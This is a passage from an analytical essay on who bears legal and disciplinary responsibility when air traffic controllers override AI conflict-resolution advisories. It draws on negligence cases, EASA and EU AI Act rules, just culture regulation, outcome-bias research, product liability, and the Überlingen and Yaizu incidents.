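A controller who chooses a workable manoeuvre with less margin is harder to judge. In the original example, turning A by 5 degrees would leave 6.8 miles between the aircraft, while slowing it by 30 knots would leave 5.7. If the controller slows A and a change in the wind uses up the extra 0.7 miles, the turn will look better in hindsight. But the test does not require the best available manoeuvre. A court would ask whether competent controllers accept a margin that thin, and experienced controllers might disagree.

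Following the manual will not always protect a controller either. In Erotokritou's account of *Hartz v United States*, a light aircraft crashed after taking off through the turbulence behind a larger one. The court found the tower controller negligent for clearing the take-off without an adequate warning, even though the pilot had documents that described the danger. A controller who has technically complied with the rule on alerts might likewise have to do more if the danger is obvious.

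The standard of care can also change with the equipment. Erotokritou quotes Sasseville, who expects developments in air traffic control technology to keep changing it. If advisories became reliable and controllers routinely checked them, a court might expect a competent controller to consider one before choosing something else, though not necessarily to accept it.

### The advisory as evidence

A claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, and the advisory could damage the controller's defence most on this point. According to Erotokritou, the court in *American Airlines v United States* held that controllers must warn pilots of dangers reasonably apparent to them. If the recorded display shows A and B marked as a conflict, with a predicted distance of 2.8 miles and a proposed turn, the controller can hardly argue that the danger was not apparent. The recording would also show how much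 time was left.

How much this proves depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose that only five in every 100 similar warnings would be followed by a loss of separation if nobody acted. A warning would then be a good reason to examine the pair of aircraft, but it would not show that a loss was likely. The claimant would also need evidence that the advisory was visible for long enough to read. Even then, the record might help the controller, because rejecting the advisory and promptly issuing another instruction suggests that the controller saw the danger and tried to deal with it.

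Ignoring an advisory is not negligence in itself. It would be closer to negligence if a rule required controllers to follow advisories, but the ICAO and FAA provisions on conflict alerts do not. In *Ingham v Eastern Airlines*, a controller had failed to tell a pilot that visibility had dropped from one mile to three quarters of a mile. The court held that controllers have no discretion to depart from the FAA manual. If an employer ordered controllers to follow every advisory, claimants could make a similar argument.

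The claimant must also show that the controller's fault caused the harm. In *Kelly v United States*, a pilot became disoriented and crashed. The claimant argued that the accident would not have happened if the controller had sent the aircraft to another airport and given better weather information, but the court found this speculative. The claim that A and B would have stayed apart if the controller had accepted the turn could fail for the same reason.

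These limits apply to compensation, but a controller may face other consequences. Erotokritou notes that a state may still act against a negligent controller and even prosecute, as Japan did after a near-collision in 2001. Employers that follow just culture, the principle of not punishing staff for honest errors, would not discipline a controller merely because an override failed.

### European rules for AI tools

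European regulators are writing rules for artificial intelligence in aviation that keep a person in charge of most decisions. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship to the user. The right-hand column shows how these levels apply to A and B.

| Level | What the system does | What it might mean for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information without a direct link to decisions | Software studies past crossings to find common problems |
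| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decision | Software proposes a turn, and the controller accepts or rejects it |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Software sends the turn, and the controller supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software keeps the pair apart by itself |

The case for holding the controller answerable is strongest at level 1, where the system does not act until the controller decides. At level 2 the controller may have to notice an automatic action and stop it, which is a weaker kind of choice. For advanced automation, EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for the decision or action, but it does not answer the question.

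EASA's 2024 guidance for levels 1 and 2, as summarised by IFATCA, also contains design objectives that bear on overrides. Developers should build systems that can process a rejected proposal and act on the rejection. If the controller refuses the right turn for A, for example, the software could calculate a descent instead of offering the same turn again. The systems should also be able to detect a user's poor decisions in a time-critical situation, alert the user and help.

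The second objective could change how an override looks afterwards. A controller who refused the turn and then disregarded an alert about that decision would have ignored two warnings. But if the software raised no alert after the refusal, the controller could argue that the lack of one was reassuring. Neither point would be conclusive, because the software could be wrong about the controller's decision just as it could be wrong about the conflict.

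This guidance is not yet binding law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in a notice, NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice in 2026 would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work includes the first notice but not a second. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper, which adds level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

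The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, is in force, and its obligations apply in stages. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. EASA is translating the part of the Act that includes Article 14 into aviation rules through NPA 2025-07.

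Article 14 affects aviation mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that later aviation rules take these requirements into account. A controller therefore can't treat Article 14 as a direct rule about air traffic control tools. It requires developers to make overrides possible, which supports the controller's authority to decide, but it doesn't specify who is answerable for an override or protect the controller when the decision turns out badly.

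### When there is too little time to choose

The main objection is that a controller can have formal authority without having control. A controller handling a dozen other aircraft may have the right to refuse an advisory but no time to check it. For this reason, IFATCA's policy of reducing controllers' responsibility as automation increases also takes account of their "ability to intervene and control automated systems". EASA likewise warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions.

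Defenders of the controller's responsibility can reply that the negligence test already allows for this. It compares the real controller with an imagined competent one who has the same display, other traffic and few seconds to act. If that controller could not have found the third aircraft in time, the real one was not negligent for missing it. ICAO's rule for TCAS also shows that regulators can suspend the controller's responsibility when control has passed elsewhere.

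The reply is weaker where written duties make no allowance for workload. The FAA lists workload, poor surveillance and the physical inability to scan among the reasons a controller may be unable to provide additional services, but it does not apply that list to separating aircraft. A controller who had too little time may therefore have failed in the duty to separate, and would have to rely on a court or employer to take the lack of time into account.

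Investigators sometimes hold a controller responsible even when the controller lacks information. Mahoney describes an incident at Austin in which a cargo aircraft nearly landed on a departing airliner in dense fog. The controller could not see the runway, but the National Transportation Safety Board still found the controller responsible for keeping an accurate mental picture of the traffic. The board also found that the FAA had contributed by not installing surface detection equipment, and that the departing crew had not been concerned enough about the arriving aircraft.

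The controller and the employer can both be answerable. An employer that leaves one controller to handle too much traffic cannot cite the controller's right to refuse advisories as proof of real control. But a controller who had two quiet minutes, saw the conflict and rejected the advised turn cannot use workload as an excuse. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs to know what else the controller was doing and why the controller refused the advisory. Display and radio recordings may establish the workload, but they may not show the reason for the refusal.

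## The case for protecting a reasoned override

The controller's reason for refusing an advisory matters even more on another view of who should be held responsible. On this view, an investigator should judge an override by what the controller knew at the time and how the controller reasoned from it, not by whether the aircraft then lost separation.

The argument for protection is that a sound decision can still turn out badly. In the earlier example, controllers who correctly choose a manoeuvre with half the advisory's risk still lose separation about five times in 1,000 encounters. They used the same information and reasoning in those five overrides as in the other 995, so an employer who punishes only the five is punishing controllers for bad luck.

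IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) lists information that controllers can weigh and a tool may lack, including pilots' intentions, airport constraints and equipment failures. It also describes some of their knowledge as tacit, meaning they learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. A controller might refuse a descent because the traffic "looked wrong" and be right. Investigators who judge the reasoning therefore have to allow for good judgement that the controller explains badly.

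### IFATCA's policy on AI tools

In its policy AAS 1.20, IFATCA demands that AI serve only as decision support and that controllers bear less responsibility as automation rises and their ability to intervene shrinks. Controllers must also be able to manage their traffic safely if the tools fail, and a safety assessment must establish whether they could intervene during a disruption. IFATCA and its member associations are to press for changes in the law on controllers' responsibility.

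The provision on reduced responsibility offers little protection for an override, because an advisory is a low level of automation and a controller who rejects one was plainly able to intervene. The policy would do more for a controller supervising software that turns aircraft A by itself. It also does not specify how much responsibility is reduced.

In 2025 IFATCA's legal committee went further, arguing that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability for it is settled. This argument was part of the committee's discussion and is not adopted policy. A controller who never switched the tool on would have no rejected advisory on the record, but an investigator could ask why they had declined a tool that might have revealed the conflict. The committee asks what liability such a refusal would bring but does not answer.

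### What just culture protects

Just culture can offer firmer support to a controller who overrides an advisory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety occurrences, defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The definition does not use the common phrase "honest error" or mention the result of the decision.

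Article 16 turns the principle into duties for employers and authorities. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of information in an occurrence report, and authorities may not use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Staff lose this protection for wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A bad result alone does not remove the protection.

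Article 16 restricts what employers and authorities do with reported information, so its protection depends on the report. Controllers must report near collisions and other significant occurrences within 72 hours, but an employer may also learn of an override from the radar recording. Article 16 offers less help in that case, and the controller would have to rely more on the employer's internal just culture rules, which the regulation requires every organisation to adopt after consulting staff representatives.

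The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration*, which IFATCA and the air navigation providers' association CANSO signed in 2015, says organisations should judge a decision on whether it was in line with experience and training, "and not on the outcome of an event". The declaration is not legally binding.

The preamble to the European Union's regulation comes close to the same rule, but for aviation authority staff rather than controllers. Recital 41 urges states not to prosecute these staff for decisions they made while analysing occurrences, if the decisions were appropriate given the information available and only hindsight proved them wrong. The reasoning applies at least as well to controllers, who have less time to gather information.

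### Three overrides

Suppose the software proposes that A descend 1,000 feet. The controller sees another aircraft climbing towards that level, doubts that it will level off in time, and slows A by 30 knots instead. This should leave 5.7 miles between A and B, but the wind changes and they pass 4.8 miles apart. Controllers are trained to check for other traffic and adjust speed, so just culture protects this reasoned disagreement. If the controller had misread the climbing aircraft's cleared level, the override would have been an honest error, which just culture would normally protect too.

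A habit of dismissing proposals is harder to classify. Suppose a controller closes every proposal unread, including the one for A and B. If the controller still checks the traffic by eye but misjudges this crossing, they have disregarded the software's solution rather than an obvious risk, which looks like ordinary carelessness at worst. The case for gross negligence is much stronger if the controller also ignores the marked conflict and never examines the pair. That case weakens if most earlier proposals were useless and supervisors tolerated the habit, because the controller's experience would then have encouraged it.

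The regulation's definition does not classify ordinary carelessness. A controller who closes a proposal unread may fall short of their training without being grossly negligent. Article 16 partly fills this gap, since it still protects a careless controller unless one of the serious exceptions applies. Countries may still differ on what counts as acceptable behaviour. A Lund University student thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concludes that it is unrealistic to expect one common European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends.

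Deliberately rejecting an advisory is different from knowingly making a mistake, though an override can look like a wilful violation because it is always deliberate. *The future of Just Culture with AI Investigation Tools* (Vink, 2023), a presentation from the Austrian air traffic provider, reports that staff had not known they were making an error in up to 80 per cent of occurrences, and had not intended the result in almost all the others.

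The distinction is less help if the employer's procedure requires controllers to follow advisories. A controller who knows the rule and refuses out of irritation commits a wilful violation, while one who has forgotten the rule does not. The answer is less clear for a controller who knows the rule but refuses because the proposed descent would put A in front of the climbing aircraft. The Luxembourg government's *Just Culture Body* describes one of the exceptions as a "deliberate breach of the rules", which seems to include this controller. Article 16 of the regulation itself says "wilful misconduct", which might not include someone who broke a rule to prevent a collision. The regulation defines neither wilful misconduct nor wilful violation, so its text does not settle the case.

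### Why AI complicates these categories

In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), air traffic controllers Baumgartner and Malakis argue that AI may require new definitions. They imagine a controller who receives a peculiar suggestion from a neural network, software whose reasoning people cannot readily inspect, and ask who is to blame if something goes wrong. The controller can compare the proposed turn with the traffic on the display, but can't tell whether the software has found a real problem or made an error.

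Baumgartner and Malakis are also concerned that controllers receive no formal training in neural networks and their limitations, since under just culture a decision is measured against the controller's training. They conclude that it will be hard to blame untrained controllers for decisions arising from AI, and that the employer must provide the training. They also treat the software's opacity as an organisational responsibility, involving engineers, testers and safety staff as well as controllers.

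This argument supports protecting a controller who follows a strange proposal as much as one who rejects it. It also suggests that the existing definition covers part of the problem, since it already gives an untrained controller a defence. Deciding what counts as an obvious risk is harder. If an opaque system marks aircraft A and B as a conflict but the display otherwise looks safe, it is unclear from the present wording whether the mark alone makes the risk obvious.

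Software that learns can also change its behaviour, as Baumgartner and Malakis point out. A controller who learned last year to distrust the descents it suggests might be relying on outdated experience, perhaps without knowing that the software has changed. IFATCA's legal committee cited Baumgartner and Malakis's work in 2025 when it called for honest error, gross negligence and wilful violations to be redefined, but neither the committee nor the two controllers proposed new definitions.

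### How the result affects the judgement

Investigators may find it hard to ignore the result of a decision, even when they intend to. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision as worse after a bad result than after a good one. The experiments described here involve medical decisions and gambles, so they apply to controllers only by analogy.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a man in pain, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the patient's death should not have changed their rating. Of eight students asked afterwards,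 seven said that results should not count, but their own ratings still showed outcome bias.

Another of their experiments resembles the replay of a rejected advisory. A man took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave his choice an average rating of 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300. An investigator who learns from a replay that the advisory would have kept A and B apart may likewise think less of the controller's decision. Even a penalty limited to such overrides would depend on something the controller could not have known.

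In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The team registered its main hypotheses and analyses in advance. On the original study's seven-point scale, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. The difference was larger when a physician made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient did (1.76 against 0.90). This may matter for controllers, who, like physicians, decide on other people's behalf. The study is the only replication listed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in FORRT's online record of repeated studies.

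In the replication, the average rating after failure was still positive, and participants held the decision-maker slightly less responsible after failure than after success, so it does not show that people condemn every decision that fails. The experiment also can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because no group rated the decision without knowing the result.

Most participants thought that the result should count. Even among the 44 who thought it should not, ratings averaged 0.96 after failure and 1.71 after success. Telling investigators to disregard a loss of separation may therefore not be enough. An employer could instead ask experienced controllers to assess the recording up to the moment of the override, without telling them what happened next. The assessors would also need to review overrides that ended well, or they would guess the result.

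A bad result can be fair evidence of a poor decision when the investigator does not know what the controller knew, as Baron and Hershey recognise. In the earlier example of 1,000 overrides, the 800 sound overrides led to about four losses of separation in total, and so did the 200 mistaken ones. A loss therefore raises the probability that a given override was mistaken from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. That justifies an inquiry, but half of these losses would follow sound decisions. Once the investigator knows everything the controller knew, the loss adds no evidence about the quality of the decision.

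### Would protection encourage careless overrides?

One objection is that controllers would dismiss good advice more readily if they expected protection, and might invent a reason for an override after a loss of separation. Baron and Hershey consider results more appropriate as evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators, as a controller facing discipline does.

Defenders of the reasoned override can answer that they want to protect the reasoning, not every refusal. They can also support examining careless overrides that end safely. In the example of 1,000 overrides, an employer who investigates only losses of separation will find about four of the 200 mistaken decisions, while a random sample of 100 overrides would contain about 20. An employer who judged every override in the sample by the same standard would therefore be stricter with controllers whose mistakes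 ended safely than one who waited for a loss of separation.

The employer would still need evidence of the controller's reason for the override. Radio recordings might contain a pilot's request to avoid a storm, and the display recording might show another aircraft climbing. Controllers could also select a short reason such as "weather" or "other traffic" when they reject an advisory, but this would take attention when they have least to spare, so the employer should give less weight to a missing reason if the controller was busy at the time.

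Employers can also correct bad habits without punishing staff. Just culture allows them to retrain a controller who closes proposals without reading them, although the controller may experience the retraining as punishment. The objection still has some merit in cases of ordinary carelessness, because Article 16 protects many careless staff so that they will report their mistakes, and some controllers may take less care as a result.

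### Employers, regulators and prosecutors

Another objection is that just culture may protect a controller from an employer but not from a prosecutor. Under the European Union's regulation, states must not bring proceedings over unintended breaches of the law that they know about only through occurrence reports, but this rule is subject to national criminal law. States may, but need not, extend the ban on using reports as evidence to civil and criminal cases, and victims can still sue under national law. The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration* does not change national judicial rules either.

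Changing the law might not be enough to close this gap. HindSight (2018), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, reported that the issue was how national judicial authorities applied existing laws, not necessarily a need for new ones. The regulation requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance how they will cooperate, and to balance the administration of justice against the continued supply of safety information. Such an agreement could give prosecutors access to expert advice on whether an override was reasonable, but prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges.

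This objection has limited practical weight for ordinary losses of separation, which rarely reach a court. But after a fatal collision, a controller who had a good reason for the override could keep the employer's support and still have to explain that reason to a criminal court.

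## The case for moving liability to providers and manufacturers

A third view is that the manufacturer and the provider, the organisation that runs the air traffic service, should be liable when an override goes wrong. Their earlier decisions affect whether it is sensible for a controller to reject an advisory. The manufacturer decides how often the software may propose a poor manoeuvre and how much the display explains. The provider chooses the tool, limits the traffic in each sector and trains the controllers. By improving the tool or the training, or by reducing the workload, these organisations could prevent many losses of separation, whereas a controller can prevent only the one on the display.

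Suppose controllers at one centre often reject sound advisories because the display gives no reasons for them. Adding reasons would cost €300,000 and prevent ten losses of separation each year. If each incident costs €50,000 in investigations, delays and damaged careers, the change saves €500,000 a year and is worth making. But if the controllers bear four fifths of that cost through lost pay and promotion, the provider would spend €300,000 to save €100,000, so it has no financial reason to act. The controllers would benefit from the change but can't rewrite the software. The figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the people who bear a cost aren't the ones who can prevent it.

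Contissa gives a similar reason for holding manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning liable without proof of fault. The manufacturer is often best placed to prevent defects, and it can absorb the loss or spread it among its customers. Contissa also reports the counter-argument that strict liability burdens software producers too heavily and may discourage useful programs. In air traffic control, this could reduce safety if a firm withdrew a tool that prevented more losses of separation than it caused.

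### Designing liability along with the tool

Contissa argues more broadly that liability is a means of governing air traffic management, which he treats as a system of interdependent people, machines, organisations and rules. Liability rules are part of that system, so lawmakers and organisations can design them to prevent accidents as well as to pay for them. They would first identify what each person and tool does and how well each task should be performed. Then they would distinguish unintentional rule violations from reckless and intentional ones, and choose a sanction or a safety incentive for each.

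For aircraft A and B, the tool's task might be to propose a manoeuvre that causes no new conflict, while the controller's task might be to check the proposal and issue an instruction. The provider's task would be to ensure the controller has enough time. If the check takes 40 seconds and the traffic allows only 20, the provider has failed before the controller decides anything. Contissa's paper proposes this approach but does not test it, and it leaves open when humans may override automatic devices.

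The ALIAS project turned the idea into a procedure called the Legal Case. The European University Institute and the firm Deep Blue ran the project from 2011 to 2013. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report*, the aim was to deal with liability while a tool is still on the drawing board, and so help to prevent "the unfair treatment of individual operators". Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013), in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM*, set out four steps:

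1. A legal analyst and technical experts describe the tool, classify how it divides each task between human and machine, and list the ways it could fail.
2. They link each failure to the people or organisations that might be liable, then map the legal arguments for and against each claim.
3. They look for ways to reduce or reallocate the risk, such as a change in design, insurance or a contract.
4. They present the results to everyone involved, who may adopt them or ask for a different arrangement.

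The first step separates active errors, which lead directly to an accident, from latent conditions such as poor training, which may lie unnoticed for years. Contissa and colleagues give the example of TCAS processors too slow to update their advisories, which could make the manufacturer or the organisations and managers involved liable. They do not work through a tool that proposes manoeuvres to controllers. Applied to A and B, the first two steps might produce something like this:

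| Possible failure | Kind | Who might be liable | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software resolves one pair at a time and proposes a descent towards a third aircraft | Latent, technical | Manufacturer | The design was state of the art |
| Controllers never learn that the software has this limit | Latent, organisational | Provider | The manufacturer did not disclose the limit |
| The display shows a wrong height for the third aircraft | Active, technical | Provider or equipment maker | The controller had time to notice the error |
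| The controller rejects a sound descent and chooses too small a turn | Active, human | Provider, as employer | A competent controller might have chosen the same turn |

An investigator starting from the recording would probably look first at the last row of the table. A provider that had drawn up the table before buying the tool would have had a chance to correct the problem in the second row. The method does not calculate how much each party should pay, and Contissa and colleagues still called it a prototype in 2013.

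In the third step, the parties can change the legal position by contract. A manufacturer might defend a flawed product by arguing that it matched the state of the art, but a buyer can insist on a clause that makes the manufacturer strictly liable for software defects. Contissa notes that software contracts usually limit the developer's liability, although such limits don't bind injured third parties. How liability is divided between provider and manufacturer therefore depends partly on their bargaining power, and the controller takes no part in that negotiation.

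### The moral crumple zone

Supporters of this view worry about an unfairness that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where operators received much of the blame although a light on the control panel had led them to believe that an open valve was closed.

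A controller who rejects advice does not fit this description well. If the controller has eight minutes, reads the proposed turn and slows aircraft A instead, nobody else has more control over the outcome. If that choice was careless, the machine's involvement alone does not make it wrong to blame the controller.

The concept fits better in the case discussed earlier, where a controller has the right to refuse an advisory but no time to check it. The controller still chooses the instruction, but under conditions that others set. If no available check would have shown in time that the advisory was sound, most of the blame belongs with whoever designed the display or set the workload.

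In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, part of NASA's work on automated separation, Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) apply a similar test to a proposed kind of flight in which software would keep aircraft apart with no pilot or controller as a backup. They define accountability as the obligation to answer for an action taken or not taken. They argue that software may be given the authority to act, but that accountability must stay with people or organisations, and that a person should be accountable only at points where that person could affect the outcome.

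Accountability would probably shift from pilots and controllers to the companies operating the aircraft, and possibly to the firms that supply those companies with traffic information. Developers would answer to the regulator through certification and, less formally, to the aircraft operators for how well their systems perform.

This supports moving accountability when the human can no longer intervene, but a controller who overrides an advisory has intervened. Lacher and colleagues' warning about "shared" accountability is more useful for that case. They think it usually means that nobody has divided the function finely enough, which can lead to confusion or scapegoating. For A and B, the manufacturer could be accountable for the predicted paths, the provider for the time available to check them, and the controller for the instruction. Lacher and colleagues treat accountability as separate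 from liability, which they leave to the courts.

### Claims against airlines, providers and states

After a fatal collision, passengers' families can claim from the airline. Contissa explains that under the Montreal Convention of 1999, the airline must pay up to a fixed limit per passenger regardless of fault. Above the limit, it can avoid paying by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party, such as the air traffic provider, was to blame. Contissa found no comparable international rules for recovering damages from the provider, which leaves those claims to national law.

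A state may have to pay even if it has handed air traffic control to someone else. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, in a part of southern Germany where the Swiss company Skyguide controlled the traffic. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported that a court in Konstanz held the German state responsible because it had never effectively transferred the "sovereign task of securing air space" to Switzerland. AviationPros' *Germany to pay damages to Russian airline for 2002 collision* reported that the airline had sought $3.3 million, but the court declined to set a sum.

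Claims of this kind depend on how the air traffic service performed, so claimants do not have to prove that a tool was defective.

### Software as a product

A claim against the manufacturer requires a defect, and lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. Contissa looked for an answer in American cases on flight charts. In *Aetna v Jeppesen*, the complaint was about the graphics on a chart for Las Vegas airport, not the data. The trial judge found the chart defective because the graphics departed radically from the publisher's usual presentation and conflicted with the words and numbers. An advisory could fail in the same way if the software calculated a sound descent for A but drew it so that it seemed to lead towards a third aircraft. A sensible controller would refuse that advisory.

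The European Union now treats software, including AI systems, as a product under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. The directive applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026, while tools already in use by then generally remain under the 1985 rules. A provider that develops software for its own use counts as the software's manufacturer.

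The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and when technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, they can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely. If a defect and a controller's mistake together cause a collision, the mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victims, though the manufacturer may seek a contribution from the provider under national law.

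Some national limits on liability will have to change under the new directive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes Spanish rules that deduct €500 from compensation for material damage and cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect at about €63 million. The directive permits neither limit. But it covers only harm to individuals, such as death, injury or damage to private property, so an ordinary loss of separation would give no one a claim.

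The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier to prove that negligence with an AI system had caused harm. Its withdrawal matters little for advisories, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a human then made the decision.

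### The Spanish judgments on TCAS

Spanish courts have ruled on a case in which pilots, rather than controllers, did not follow automated advice. The Russian crew at Überlingen followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. Relatives of 30 of the dead sued two American manufacturers of TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS. They first sued in the United States, but a New Jersey court declined the case in favour of Spain, the flight's destination (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012, *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens*).

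The relatives alleged three defects. TCAS failed to reverse its instructions, as it should have, when the aircraft stayed on a collision course. The manufacturers had known since 1995 that the reversal software was faulty and had not corrected it. The pilot's manual did not make clear that crews must follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it.

In 2010 the court of first instance in Barcelona found only the third defect proven, and held that the inadequate manual had contributed to the Russian pilot's error. The awards listed in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) add up to about $10.5 million, or $350,000 per victim. The relatives had asked each company for millions of dollars per victim, including punitive damages, which the court refused.

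In 2012 the appeal court found all three defects proven, according to Rodríguez Fernández (2015), in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*. In 2015 the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, partly overturned that decision. It accepted that the manufacturers could sell only the design that the aviation authorities had approved, and the FAA had not yet authorised the software correction. It is unclear how far this excused them. Rodríguez Fernández concludes that the failure to reverse still counted as a defect, but according to the summary published with the judgment, the manufacturers were not liable for the design. On both accounts, they remained liable for the manual.

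The Tribunal Supremo also found serious failings in Swiss air traffic control. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, divides damages according to each party's contribution, so the court halved the amount ACSS had to pay. New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, did not allow damages to be divided with a party outside the lawsuit.

The court's reasoning about causation matters most for advisories. A safety device is meant to prevent harm that may begin with someone else's mistake, so if a defect stops it from working, the manufacturer can't escape liability merely by pointing to that mistake. By analogy, a manufacturer could be partly liable for an override if its instructions left controllers unsure how far to trust the tool. The analogy is imperfect because a manual can require pilots always to obey TCAS, while controllers are free to refuse a conflict advisory.

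### When the refused advice was right

Manufacturers can correctly reply that the software caused nothing if it proposed a sound descent, displayed it clearly and in good time, and the controller refused it. Without the tool, the controller would have given the same instruction. In this plain case, neither the directive nor the Spanish reasoning would make the manufacturer pay, because the product had no defect.

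But the tool's past errors may have led the controller to reject its advice. Suppose 40 of the last 100 descents it proposed were unusable, and the controller has learned to dismiss its proposals. The next one is sound, and the controller dismisses it too. A claimant would have to show that the controller would have accepted the same proposal from a more reliable tool.

Records from another centre could help show whether the tool's poor record led to this particular refusal. Controllers there might have a reliable version and refuse 10 of every 100 sound descents, while controllers here refuse 50. If the centres are otherwise alike, about 40 of those 50 refusals would not have happened with the better tool, so the chance that the poor record led to this one is about 80 per cent. Differences in traffic or training would weaken the inference.

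The reply is a defence only for the manufacturer. The provider, as the employer, is liable for a controller's negligence however good the tool was, so in the ordinary case the provider pays, but it can still discipline the controller afterwards. Most losses of separation never lead to a claim, so moving liability would leave the extra penalty for an override in place for nearly all of them unless the provider also changed its disciplinary rules.

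Moving liability can give the provider the same distorted incentive that the penalty gives the controller. In the earlier example, following the advisory carries a 1 per cent risk of a loss of separation, and overriding it carries a 0.5 per cent risk. Let L be the cost of a loss. Suppose a contract makes the manufacturer pay three quarters of L if the controller followed the advisory, but makes the provider pay all of it after an override. Following the advisory then costs the provider 0.010 × 0.25L = 0.0025L on average, and overriding it costs 0.005L. The provider would save money by ordering controllers to follow the advisory, even though that doubles the number of losses. Splitting the cost the same way in both cases would remove this incentive, but the manufacturer would then pay when controllers rejected its sound advice.

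## The case for making the advisory binding

An order to follow every advisory can have a better motive than saving money. If the rules leave the controller no choice when time is short, and protect anyone who obeys, the dilemma that IFATCA described in 2003 disappears. If the proposed manoeuvre fails, investigators examine the software and the people who approved it. They can't blame the controller for rejecting an alternative, because the rules allowed none.

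The case for making the advisory binding is strongest when little time remains. In the earlier example of 1,000 encounters, overriding the advisory reduced losses of separation only if controllers were right more than two thirds of the time. A controller with eight minutes to study aircraft A and B may do better than that. But a controller who has just noticed them, with a minute left and other pilots calling, may be right only half the time, and would then do better to follow the advisory. A binding rule can help even if the software makes mistakes, as long as it does better than a hurried controller.

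A rule also helps when two people must coordinate. When two aircraft approach each other at the same height, it matters little which one climbs, provided the other descends. Two sensible crews deciding separately may both descend. TCAS prevents this by giving them opposite orders. After two events in which a crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, ICAO made clear that TCAS takes priority. Both events involved pilots' decisions, so the evidence applies to controllers only by analogy.

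### Yaizu, 31 January 2001

Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 people, was approaching from the west at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller was handling both under a supervisor. The trainee had been busy with up to 14 aircraft a few minutes earlier, but made only four radio calls in the last two minutes or so before the emergency, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. Both controllers had nevertheless forgotten the DC-10. At 15:53:50 the 747 began a planned left turn near Yaizu, which put it on a path crossing the DC-10's.

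| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | A conflict alert appears on the controllers' display, which shows the 747 at 36,700 feet and the DC-10 at 37,000 |
| 15:54:18–19 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 15:54:27–32 | The trainee tells the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 15:54:34–35 | TCAS advises the DC-10 to descend and the 747 to climb |
| 15:54:38–41 | The trainee tells the DC-10 to turn right, and gets no answer |
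| 15:54:49–52 | TCAS advises the DC-10 to descend faster, while the trainee again tells it to turn |
| 15:54:55–57 | The supervisor takes over the radio and tells flight "957" to descend, but no such flight is in the area |
| 15:55:02–05 | The supervisor tells the 747 to climb, and gets no answer |
| 15:55:06 | TCAS advises the 747 to climb faster, but its captain is diving to avoid a collision |
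| 15:55:11 | The 747 passes just below the DC-10 |

The Supreme Court of Japan later put the gap between the aircraft at about 10 metres. EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) gives 130 feet, or 40 metres. The dive threw people into the air and injured 100, nine of them seriously.

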